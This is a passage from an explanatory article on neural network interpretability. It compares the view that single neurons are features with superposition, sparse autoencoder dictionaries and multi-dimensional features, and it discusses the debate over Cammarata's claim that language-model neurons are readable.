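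They suspected that the different meanings of such a neuron overlap superficially, as the spellings of the "Phil" words do, and then extend in separate directions, but they hadn't ruled out coincidence. In CLIP, one neuron can respond to an idea in many visual forms, but a high activation of the "Christmas/Ass" neuron is not enough to conclude that an image is about Christmas.

Even the cleaner neurons have fuzzy boundaries. Goh and colleagues labelled about 650 images that activated a "Donald Trump" neuron to different degrees. Among images with activations more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% were related to Trump. The neuron also responded, more weakly, to Mike Pence. That response could be read as an error, or as a sign that the neuron represents something broader, such as association with Trump. Goh and colleagues preferred the second reading, and described such neurons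 as responding to a range of associated people, with the strongest response to one of them.

There is also evidence that CLIP uses these neurons. The team noticed that a neuron for piggy banks responded to dollar signs, and guessed that adding dollar signs might make CLIP misclassify other images. When they printed dollar signs over ordinary photographs, CLIP classified 36.4% of the photographs as piggy banks. The dollar signs must affect other neurons too, so this test is less direct than an ablation, but it is impressive that studying one neuron led to a correct prediction about the whole model. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2025) traced each neuron's effect through later attention heads to the output. They found that any given neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images.

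CLIP recognises far more than it has individual neurons for. Goh and colleagues noted that the vast majority of people it can identify have no neuron of their own. It represents them, and many emotions, with combinations of neurons. "Jealous", for instance, is roughly a "success" neuron plus a "grumpy" neuron. However, OpenAI's summary of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, reports that CLIP can often tell that a photograph shows San Francisco, but that the team could find neither a San Francisco neuron nor a sensible combination such as "California" plus "city".

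### The sentiment neuron

The neuron view also had an early success with text. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. They found that one of its units tracked whether a review was positive or negative, although the training had used no sentiment labels. Fixing the unit at a high or low value changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues count this work, Network Dissection and the CLIP study among the early findings that neurons align closely with recognisable concepts.

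The sentiment unit is weaker evidence about today's language models. Radford's network was a recurrent network that read text one character at a time and carried a memory forward. The sentiment unit was part of that memory, not a hidden unit in a transformer's MLP layer. Sentiment is also an unusually easy feature to find in product reviews, since it affects word choice almost everywhere.

### Why images suit the view

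The neuron view is easier to test in image models because their inputs are continuous. Researchers can brighten a pixel slightly or rotate a curve by one degree and measure how a neuron's activation changes. Feature visualisation relies on this continuity, since it adjusts an image in many small steps to increase a neuron's activation. Tokens are discrete, so researchers can't change "Tower" into "Bridge" gradually in the same way.

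The architecture of image models also gives some reason to expect each neuron to be a feature. Nanda points out that every set of activations in a convolutional network comes straight after a ReLU, so every layer has the privileged axes that a transformer's residual stream lacks. Olah compares neurons to bytes of computer memory in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022). Processors operate on whole bytes, which makes programs more likely to keep related information in one byte. Non-linear functions that operate on single neurons may likewise make networks more likely to keep a feature in one neuron.

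People are also good at seeing what a set of pictures has in common. They can recognise a page of dog snouts in a second, but can spend several minutes on twenty passages of text, each with one token highlighted, and still be puzzled. This makes it quicker to form a hypothesis about an image neuron, but it could bias the comparison with language models. A language neuron may seem meaningless only because its feature, perhaps some grammatical condition on the next word, is hard to notice.

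Finally, InceptionV1 was small enough for people to study by hand. At five minutes per neuron, studying its 10,000 neurons would take one person about 830 hours. At the same pace, studying the neurons of Gemma 3 4B, a small language model by current standards, would take more than 14 years of full-time work.

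## The view that features are directions spread over many neurons

Examining a language model's neurons one at a time might not reveal its features, because there may be far more features than neurons. Language models can use an enormous number of names, places, idioms and programming functions, most of which are very rare. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues note that language models have learned information about several of the paper's own authors, who presumably appear in far fewer than one in a million tokens. A neuron reserved for one of these people would be inactive almost all the time.

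The main alternative to the neuron view is that each feature is a direction involving many neurons, and that a layer has room for more of these directions than it has neurons because they can overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. It relies on few features being active at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) summarises the assumed proportions as follows, with ≪ meaning "far fewer than":

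active features ≪ neurons ≪ features ≪ patterns of active features

If this is right, a layer approximates a much larger layer in which every feature has its own neuron, and the overlaps add some noise.

### Why there is room for so many directions

Directions are a convenient way for a neural network to store properties, because a neuron can pick out a property stored this way with a single weighted sum. Elhage and colleagues cite a famous example from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", which suggests that gender and royalty each have a direction.

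A layer with n neurons has at most n directions that are all exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with n. The dot product of two random directions of length 1 is a sum of n small terms, some positive and some negative, which mostly cancel. Its typical size is 1/√n, or about 0.016 for n = 4,096. Dot products above 0.1, which correspond to angles more than about 6 degrees from perpendicular, are extremely rare. By a standard bound, 28,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions would contain, on average, fewer than one pair that overlaps that much. Doubling the number of dimensions squares the number of directions, to roughly 780 million.

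These overlaps cause interference, in which a weighted sum that reads one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature. If 100 other features are active at strength 1, along random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the combined error is typically about √100 × 0.016, or 0.16, which is small compared with the feature's own reading of 1. If 4,000 others were active, the error would be about as large as the reading. Superposition therefore only works well when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

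### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network would learn to overlap its features, using a model small enough to understand completely. Its input x is a list of n numbers, each standing for one feature. Every feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

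h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction for one feature. Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with every direction, which gives a reading for each feature. The biases b shift the readings up or down before ReLU acts on them. Training then minimises the squared errors, each multiplied by the importance I of its feature:

loss = sum over all inputs and features of I × (x − x′)²

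A feature's importance is how useful it is for the task. For example, a floppy-ear feature is very useful to a network that has to tell dog breeds apart.

Without the final ReLU, superposition never lowers the loss. One part of the loss falls as the model represents more features, and another rises with the squared dot product of every pair of directions. The loss is lowest when the model gives the m most important features perpendicular directions and drops the rest. With the ReLU, superposition can help because negative outputs become zero, so negative overlaps cause no error while only one feature is active.

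Suppose a model must represent three equally important features in two dimensions. It can place their directions 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a dot product of −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two features are active, their readings are each 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the third is −1. The output is 0.5, 0.5 and 0, when it should be 1, 1 and 0. If all three are active, all three readings are zero.

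Whether this beats dropping a feature depends on how often features occur together. For simplicity, suppose each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The triangle has a squared error of 0.5 when two features are active and 3 when all three are, which averages to 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Storing two features perfectly and always guessing p for the third has an average error of p(1 − p). If each feature is present 5% of the time, the error is 0.004 for the triangle and 0.048 for dropping one. At 60%, the errors are 0.86 and 0.24. The triangle has the lower error only when p is below one third.

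The trained models switched strategies in much the same way. With five features of varying importance in two dimensions, and no sparsity, the model gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five in a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a dot product of about 0.31, so an active feature adds a small positive error to its neighbours' outputs. ReLU removes only negative values, so the model learned negative biases that pushed these errors below zero.

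Elhage and colleagues trained models with two features and only one dimension, varying the sparsity and the second feature's importance. Such a model can ignore either feature, or it can store one as positive numbers and the other as negative numbers, but then it can't represent both at once. As sparsity and importance varied, the best option changed abruptly, both in the trained models and in an exact calculation.

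Superposition might also help explain adversarial examples. An attacker could change the measured value of an important feature by making small changes to many other features whose directions overlap slightly with it. In the toy models, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, but the team was hesitant to say how much this matters in practice.

The experiment is convincing evidence that ordinary training can produce superposition. It is much weaker evidence about language models, because the researchers chose the features, made them sparse and gave the model too few dimensions to store them separately. They considered it "very unclear" which results would carry over to real networks.

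### How overlapping features make neurons look polysemantic

The compressed numbers in this toy model aren't neurons, because no non-linear function acts on them. When Elhage and colleagues applied a ReLU to them, many features each corresponded to a single neuron. As the features became sparser, more of the neurons responded to several features, and some networks contained both neurons that responded to one feature and neurons that responded to several.

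They then trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 inputs. The absolute value of x is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which takes two neurons to compute, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 inputs unless the inputs share neurons. When the inputs were sparse, the network found useful approximations for more inputs than it had neurons, so superposition can support computation as well as storage. However, *Spectral Superposition* (2026) cites a proof that computing with features in superposition takes more resources than merely representing them.

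Many neurons in the absolute-value network had a large weight for one input and small weights for others. Their highest activations nearly all came from the main input, but their weaker activations came from a mixture of inputs. Someone who read only the top-activating examples would have concluded that each of these neurons responded to just one input.

If a real layer used superposition, a neuron's activation would be a sum over the active features, with each feature contributing its strength multiplied by the neuron's coefficient in that feature's direction. A neuron with a coefficient of 0.5 for Korean text and 0.4 for academic citations would respond to both, and a researcher would call it polysemantic. In the toy models, features were most likely to interfere with each other if they rarely occurred together, because such interference does little damage. This could explain why a polysemantic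 neuron often responds to things that seem unrelated, such as cars and dogs in InceptionV1.

### Polysemanticity without superposition

Polysemanticity is something researchers observe in neurons, and superposition is one possible explanation for it, though researchers sometimes use the two words interchangeably. Suppose a layer has to multiply two numbers, x and y. It could use the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, with some neurons approximating each square. A neuron that responds to large values of x + y would then seem to have two meanings, "x is large" and "y is large". But there is no superposition, because the layer represents only two features and has more than two neurons.

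The training objective can also favour mixed neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four equally common kinds of text, A to D, each followed by its own token. The network has a single neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens for the other three kinds, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens, and its average loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69.

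The team had hoped to build language models without superposition, and trained some in which neurons typically activated one at a time. Those neurons were still polysemantic. This result and the reasoning above led the team to look for features in ordinary models after training instead.

Accidents of training also cause features to share a neuron. *Spectral Superposition* describes work in which random starting weights put several features on one neuron early in training, and later updates reinforced this overlap.

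Finding many polysemantic neurons is therefore only weak evidence for superposition. Better evidence would be finding more directions than neurons, where each direction has a clear meaning and affects what the model does.

### Thousands of features from 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues searched for such directions in a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, which they had trained on 100 billion tokens. They recorded the neurons' activations on 8 billion tokens and trained sparse autoencoders to reproduce them. Each autoencoder learned a dictionary of between 512 and 131,072 items. The loss was the squared error plus a sparsity penalty proportional to the sum of the items' activations. They studied a dictionary with 4,096 items most closely.

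One of its items responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which this item was active and 98% of those on which its activation was above 5. Removing the item made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. None of the 512 neurons matched it. Only one had any Arabic among its top 20 examples, and that was a single passage. The item's direction had coefficients of at least 0.1 in size on 27 neurons, and the neuron that tracked it best responded to a mixture of non-English languages. A researcher who examined only neurons would almost certainly have missed the feature.

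The team had picked this item because it was easy to check, so they also compared items with neurons more broadly. Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, scored 162 items and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of activations. The rubric had a maximum of 14 points:

- up to 3 for Jermyn's confidence in an interpretation;
- up to 5 for how well the most strongly activating tokens fitted it;
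- up to 3 for how well the tokens promoted in the output fitted it;
- up to 3 for how specific it was.

When some of the promoted tokens didn't fit, Jermyn could give one point if their effects were clearly separate in size from those of the others. The median score was 12 for the dictionary items and 0 for the neurons. Jermyn scored the dictionary items one range of activations at a time. A score of 0 meant that Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis.

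In an automated version, Anthropic's language model Claude wrote an explanation of each item or neuron and then used it to judge which output tokens the item or neuron would promote. Claude was right 74% of the time for items and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

These differences are large, although the human scores came from one person who had worked on the project. The model may also have been an especially hard case for the neuron view, because 512 neurons is very few for a network trained on 100 billion tokens. We would expect many features to share each neuron in such a model, even if fewer did in larger models.

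The team also checked whether the dictionary was just picking up patterns in the text by shuffling the transformer's weights and training another dictionary on the result. Many of the new dictionary's items responded to single tokens, and the team couldn't make much sense of the rest, so the meaningful items in the original seem to depend on what the transformer had learned. The team also trained a second transformer from a different random start. The typical item had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the second model's dictionary, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This suggests that the items are not accidents of one training run, though dictionaries can be unstable in other ways.

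In a replication published with Bricken and colleagues' paper, Nanda measured how widely the items' directions were spread over the neurons of another one-layer model. A single neuron accounted well for 4% of the directions, and between two and ten neurons for another 4%. The remaining 92% involved many neurons. Nanda found this surprising, and noted that the neuron axes were still statistically special.

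The toy model's directions spread out fairly evenly because this reduced interference, but the dictionary's directions formed clusters of related features. Bricken and colleagues suspect that features with similar effects on the output end up close together.

### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether the method would work on a large model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained dictionaries with about 1, 4 and 34 million items on the residual stream at the model's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 items were active per token.

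The stream has no neurons, so the team compared the items with neurons in all the layers before it. For 82% of a random sample of items, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. The team also read the examples for 50 random items and 50 random neurons, and found that the neurons typically responded to several unrelated contexts. An automated comparison of 100 of each also favoured the items.

The low correlations mean that the dictionary's features were not just copies of individual neurons, but they don't imply that the neurons are polysemantic. A "Golden Gate Bridge" direction in the stream could receive contributions from one neuron that responds to the bridge's name, another to descriptions of it and another to San Francisco landmarks. Each neuron could have a clear meaning and still correlate weakly with the total. The direct readings of neurons are better evidence of whether they are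 polysemantic, but the samples were small.

The best-known results come from steering, in which researchers fix an item's activation at a chosen value while the model writes. One item responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it, although researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. When they fixed this item's activation at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

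Another item responded to errors in code. It was active on a misspelled variable in three programming languages and on a division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the item was fixed at a high value, Claude produced an error message for correct code. When it was fixed at a strongly negative value, Claude gave the output that code containing an error would have produced without the error. A third item was active on functions that add numbers, including functions that add only by calling another function. Raising its value made Claude answer that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3.

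Steering an item to several times its normal maximum puts a model into states that never occur in ordinary use. Experiments that start with items at their normal levels and remove them are therefore more informative about what the model usually does. In one such experiment, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a sentence in which John asks to be alone, followed by "John feels". The items that contributed most to "sad" over "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. Together with the steering results, this is good evidence that Claude uses directions in its residual stream, though individual neurons may still write to those directions in a readable way.

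### Where the predictions differ

| | If each neuron is a feature | If features are spread over many neurons |
|---|---|---|
| A rare property that the model uses | Has its own neuron | Has a direction, but usually no neuron |
| Removing one neuron | Removes one property | Slightly disturbs many properties |
| A neuron's weaker activations | Same property as the strongest ones | Often unrelated to the strongest ones |
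| Weights connecting unrelated features | Close to zero | Small but not zero |

The Arabic item illustrates the first difference, and the phrase neurons found by sparse probing are also relevant to it. The issue in the last row has become a practical problem. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study connections that exist only because features overlap. Researchers explaining a model's response to one example can ignore inactive features, so these connections do little harm there. But the team sees them as a central obstacle to describing a model's circuits in general.

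Superposition is compatible with a few neurons that each represent a single feature, because the toy models have them too, mainly for the most important features. Strong evidence against the view would be that most neurons in a large language model, including those for rare properties, each have one meaning across their whole range of activations. Failing to find a direction for some property is only weak evidence against it, since a larger dictionary might contain that direction.

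### The part that dictionaries don't explain

To measure how much their dictionaries missed, Bricken and colleagues replaced the 512 neurons' activations with the reconstructions and checked how much worse the transformer's predictions became. With 4,096 items, the damage was 21% of what removing the MLP layer would have caused. With 131,072 items, it was 5.5%. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained.

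Some of this error probably comes from features that the dictionaries are too small to include. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found items for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They estimate that a dictionary would need around a billion working items to include a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens. Finding every feature would take far more computation than training Claude did. The sparsity penalty used to train autoencoders also adds error, because it makes their items less active than they should be.

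But larger dictionaries may not remove all of the error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides the error into a part that a linear function of the model's activations can predict and a part that it can't. An autoencoder trained on the second part had a higher reconstruction error and less interpretable items than one trained on the first. This suggests that the second part doesn't consist only of rarer features of the usual kind, since we would expect a new dictionary to find those about as easily.

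Neurons don't have this problem, because their contributions add up exactly to the MLP layer's output. The case for accepting an approximate description instead depends heavily on neurons being hard to interpret. The direct evidence for that here is one rater's scores for a very small model and samples of 50 to 100 neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet.

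## The view that language-model neurons are readable after all

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, now at the AI startup Goodfire, argued that people can understand most neurons in modern language models. The claim appears in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay that presents a working hypothesis. Cammarata had earlier helped persuade the field that neurons mix unrelated features, and now considers that view a mistake. Cammarata was part of the team behind *Zoom In*, *Curve Detectors* and the CLIP study. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found the circuit in which a car feature appears to spread over dog neurons. It became the original example of superposition, but Cammarata now says that they misread it.

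If the neurons are already readable, researchers can study the network itself. They need a learned dictionary only if superposition has mixed features together in the neurons, and the dictionary introduces errors because it approximates the network.

Cammarata's hypothesis is weaker than the claim that each neuron is one feature. It allows a neuron pole to have a main function with several smaller ones, or sometimes two functions. Cammarata denies that the functions sharing a neuron are usually an arbitrary mixture.

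### How a neuron grows

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one pattern extends during training to an adjacent pattern, and then to one adjacent to that. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, because "diy" contains "iy" and means "do it yourself". But the full phrase doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the first and last patterns would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

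The idea goes back to the CLIP study, whose team suspected that the neuron for Philadelphia, the Philippines and Philip had begun with a similarity in spelling and broadened from there. Cammarata had not yet watched neurons develop over training, but has since done so and reports seeing the same pattern everywhere.

This may happen because of how training updates weights. Each training example changes a gated neuron's up weights by an amount proportional to σ(gate), which is about 2.86 for a gate of 3 and −0.14 for a gate of −3. Other things being equal, an example that produces a gate of 3 therefore changes the weights about 20 times as much as one that produces a gate of −3, so a neuron learns mainly from inputs that already open its gate.

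A neuron that detects the letters "iy" responds to "diy". Earlier layers may have added information about home improvement to the residual stream at that token, and the neuron can learn to respond to this information as well as to the letters. If the stream contains the same information at the end of "do it yourself", the neuron will begin to respond there too.

However, this mechanism could equally strengthen the accidental overlaps that *Spectral Superposition* describes, so a neuron's meanings will not necessarily be related. Whether related growth or accidental overlap is more common in real models is an empirical question.

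### Telling growth apart from superposition

Cammarata describes superposition as a second principle of learning. When a network runs out of neurons, it stops grouping related things and starts combining unrelated things that don't interfere with each other. Many combinations would work almost equally well, so knowing one thing that activates a neuron tells us almost nothing about the others. It would tell us a lot under recursive generalization, where a neuron that responds to "diy" might also respond to "do it yourself" or to advice about shelves, but we wouldn't expect it to respond to Portuguese verbs.

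Finding related meanings in one neuron does not show that superposition is rare, though. In Bricken and colleagues' dictionary, related features clustered in similar directions, and features with similar directions have similar coefficients on each neuron. We would therefore expect some neurons to respond to related things even if superposition is common.

A neuron's history during training is more informative. If recursive generalization is right, saved copies of a model from different stages of training should show the intermediate steps in order, with "diy" appearing before "do it yourself". If a neuron gained a new meaning unconnected to anything it already detected, that would count against recursive generalization.

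Weak activations also help to distinguish the two views. Under both, the examples that activate a neuron most strongly can share a clear subject, but superposition predicts that the weaker activations will be an unrelated mixture. Cammarata says they are mostly for related things. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump activates weakly for MAGA hats and people connected to him, and a neuron for the Titanic activates weakly for other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period.

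The views also differ about smaller networks. If networks cope with a shortage of neurons mainly through superposition, a smaller network should have more neurons that respond to arbitrary mixtures of features. Cammarata instead expects its neurons to be broader, and reports this pattern in image classifiers. For example, a smaller network might have one neuron for cars in general where a larger network has several for particular kinds of car.

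### The audit of Qwen3-32B

For language models, Cammarata's main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters.

| What the neuron pole does | Estimated share of poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

Cammarata reports similar results for other models, including Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters. The results also seem to hold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their MLP neurons for each token.

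These shares are far higher than the figures from 2023. The median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' study scored 0 out of 14, and an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata credits better tools and newer models for the change.

The standards have also changed, so the figures are not directly comparable. The 2023 rubric gave points for specific interpretations and used examples from the whole range of activations. In the new audit, a neuron can count as having "one main job" even if some of its weaker activations don't fit that job exactly.

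The audit counts poles, so 90% is the share of poles with one main job, not the share of whole neurons. Counting poles separately is reasonable given how gated neurons work. If a neuron's two poles were independent, 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, but even these "clean" neurons could have two meanings, because the two jobs could differ.

A few per cent is also a large number of poles. Gemma 3 27B, a model of roughly similar size, has about 1.33 million neurons and so 2.67 million poles. If 2 to 4% of those poles could not be explained, that would be between 53,000 and 107,000 poles.

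Cammarata warns against taking the percentages too literally. They vary with layer depth and with how many small circuits a neuron takes part in. They also depend on how functions are counted, such as whether handling closely related idioms in two languages is one function or two.

The threshold for ignoring weak activations also has a big effect. Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 tokens and its highest activation is 10. The top 1% of its activations is always 10 tokens, but the number with activations above 5 could be 3 or 400, depending on the neuron. Cammarata is somewhat against imposing one standard on every neuron, and prefers to trust the range of activations each has learned.

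Cammarata examined smaller samples more closely and found that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, judging only by their strong activations. Cammarata considers a single score fairly unimportant and included one because early reviewers felt lost without a rough number. Cammarata thinks it is more important to ask why particular things share a neuron.

### Who decides what is related?

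The Titanic neuron illustrates one difficulty in answering that question. An automated tool reported that the neuron had some unrelated functions. Cammarata's team looked more closely and found that it was often detecting that "boat" was about to come next. The tool had missed this because it considered only the preceding text. Cammarata says that apparently unrelated functions almost always have an explanation like this.

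This view may be a fair correction, like the finding that a confusing neuron in InceptionV1 responded to the rims of cups. But people are good at finding connections when they expect one. For example, they can link the Titanic to Victorian novels through steam engines and railways. Each step is plausible, and if a chain of any length counts as recursive generalization, no combination of meanings could refute the view. Re-examining only the neurons that seem unreadable can also only increase the number judged readable, so researchers should check the ones that seem readable just as closely.

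A fair test would ask judges whether two meanings are related without telling them whether both belong to the same neuron. Each meaning would be represented by a group of passages that activate its neuron. In some pairs, both groups would come from one neuron, and in the rest they would come from different neurons chosen at random from the same layer.

Suppose the judges call 80% of the real pairs related, but also 60% of the random ones. If they recognise every true relation, and see a false one in 60% of arbitrary pairs, then the true share r satisfies

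r + 0.6 × (1 − r) = 0.8

which gives r = 0.5. With only 20% of the random pairs called related, the same 80% would imply a true share of 75%. A figure like "90% have one main job" is hard to interpret without a baseline of this kind.

Another possible baseline is the same procedure applied to random directions, which would show whether neurons are easier to explain than arbitrary mixtures of neurons. Tigges and colleagues include this comparison in their companion study to the essay. They also accept that whether a neuron has one meaning can depend on what counts as a single concept, so they classify neurons mainly by what they do in circuits.

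A neuron that responds to unrelated inputs can still be readable if it is judged by its function. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that promotes "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. One could reasonably say that this neuron has a single function.

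### The reception

The essay drew a lot of attention within days. One researcher called it a major moment in scientific history, according to a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage in *Media Monitor* (2026). In November, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been particularly interested in Cammarata's work while OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire.

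According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. The first criticism is close to Cammarata's own description of the essay as a working hypothesis. They disagree on the second, because Cammarata thinks readable neurons would remove the need to untangle a network before studying it. Potts nonetheless defended interpretability research in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, partly on the grounds that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built.

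Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Hilton estimated that the field understands less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 90% figure, because knowing what a neuron responds to is only part of understanding a computation. Two neighbouring layers of Gemma 3 4B have 10,240 neurons each, so there are about 105 million possible pairs between them. Good labels would make each connection easier to interpret, but researchers would still have to find out which connections matter and how they work together.

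Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture of interpretability. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) adds that Nanda thinks the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely.

Cammarata responded that some people had taken the claims too far and that the essay does not offer a full solution. Cammarata also acknowledged that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. That concession is important because a model could have mostly readable neurons and still represent many features only through combinations of them.

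Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposes a way to reconcile the two views. Linsefors expects a typical model to have something like superposition in its residual stream but not in its MLP neurons, because the stream needs compression much more and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Linsefors also cites a method that divides a model's MLP weights into components and finds fewer active components than there are neurons. If Linsefors is right, this could explain why researchers can steer a model with overlapping directions in its stream even though its individual neurons are readable. The argument doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning, because polysemanticity can have other causes.

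Another reply concerns the number of neurons that researchers would have to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But because the largest model has far more neurons, it still needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. This suggests that complete explanations of larger models will be longer, though it is not evidence that individual neurons are hard to understand.

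The choice of text matters too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but points out that a major purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A neuron that does one thing on ordinary text might do something else on a very unusual prompt, and an audit using only ordinary text would miss it.

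## The view that there is no fixed list of features

A fourth view is that a network has no definite set of features to find. People who favour neurons or directions usually assume that it has one, though they disagree about where the features are. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, two different lists of features described the same pictures equally well. For real models, the argument relies on properties that vary along a curve, on dictionaries that change each time researchers train them, and on the possibility that networks have no cleanly separate parts. Some of this evidence counts against any simple list of features, and some only against lists that come from sparse autoencoders.

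### Days arranged in a circle

The days of the week form a cycle, which a single direction can't represent well. Suppose a model places the seven days at equal distances around a circle, with Monday at 0 degrees, Tuesday at about 51 degrees and Sunday at about −51 degrees. A day's position along Monday's direction is the cosine of its angle, which is 1 for Monday and 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. No other direction puts the days in calendar order, because the position along any line rises and then falls around the circle. Two numbers, such as the cosine and sine of the angle, identify the day and preserve the order.

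In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles like this in language models. They wanted to distinguish features that need several dimensions from combinations of simpler features, such as latitude and longitude, which could be two independent features. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates divides it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. To find candidates, they grouped sparse autoencoder items with similar directions and plotted the activations reconstructed from each group. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, three groups produced circles, one each for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century.

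They then tested whether two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, use their circles to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Both models got about 60% of the weekday questions right. On similar questions about months, Mistral 7B got 87% right and Llama 3 8B got 99%. The team moved the activation at the token for the starting day or month to another point on the circle, and set everything outside the circle to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing all of the layer's activations at that token.

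This is good evidence that the models use the circles, but not that most features are multi-dimensional. Engels and colleagues found few other multi-dimensional features that they could interpret, and they don't know whether few exist or their method missed some. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so having a circle doesn't mean that a model can calculate with it.

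### Counting characters along a curve

Many emails and source files have a fixed line width. To predict where a line will break, a language model has to track how many characters the line already contains, although its input is tokens rather than characters. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, does this.

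They averaged the residual stream over many tokens for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. A linear probe could predict the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. From the probe result alone, a researcher might well have concluded that the model represented the count along a single direction.

A curve is a sensible compromise between putting all 150 counts on one straight line and giving each count its own dimension. On a straight line, neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart unless the largest ones had enormous values. Separate dimensions would waste most of the space. A curve in several dimensions can also be rotated, and one of the model's attention heads rotates the curve for the current count so that it lines up, with a small offset, with another curve for the line width. The head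 therefore responds when the line of text is nearly full.

The team checked that the model uses the curve. Removing the six dimensions made predictions much worse when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. In another experiment, the model was 42 characters into a line with a limit of 50, and the next word was "aluminum", which didn't fit. Replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts changed whether the model predicted a line break.

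The team's learned dictionary describes the same curve with ten items. One is active when the count is between about 35 and 55 characters, the next between about 45 and 65, and so on. Usually two or three are active at once, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. Gurnee and colleagues consider the curve and the ten items valid descriptions of the same thing, but think the items make the explanation needlessly complicated. Similar items appeared in dictionaries of different sizes, so the division into ranges was not completely arbitrary.

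Image models have the same ambiguity at the level of neurons. The ten curve detectors in InceptionV1 each respond to a range of orientations, and together they cover the full circle. We could count ten features, one per neuron, or a single feature, orientation, that ten neurons sample. But a list of features can include entries with several dimensions, as Engels and colleagues propose, so curved properties rule out only lists in which every entry is a single neuron or direction.

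### Whether the space between the days means anything

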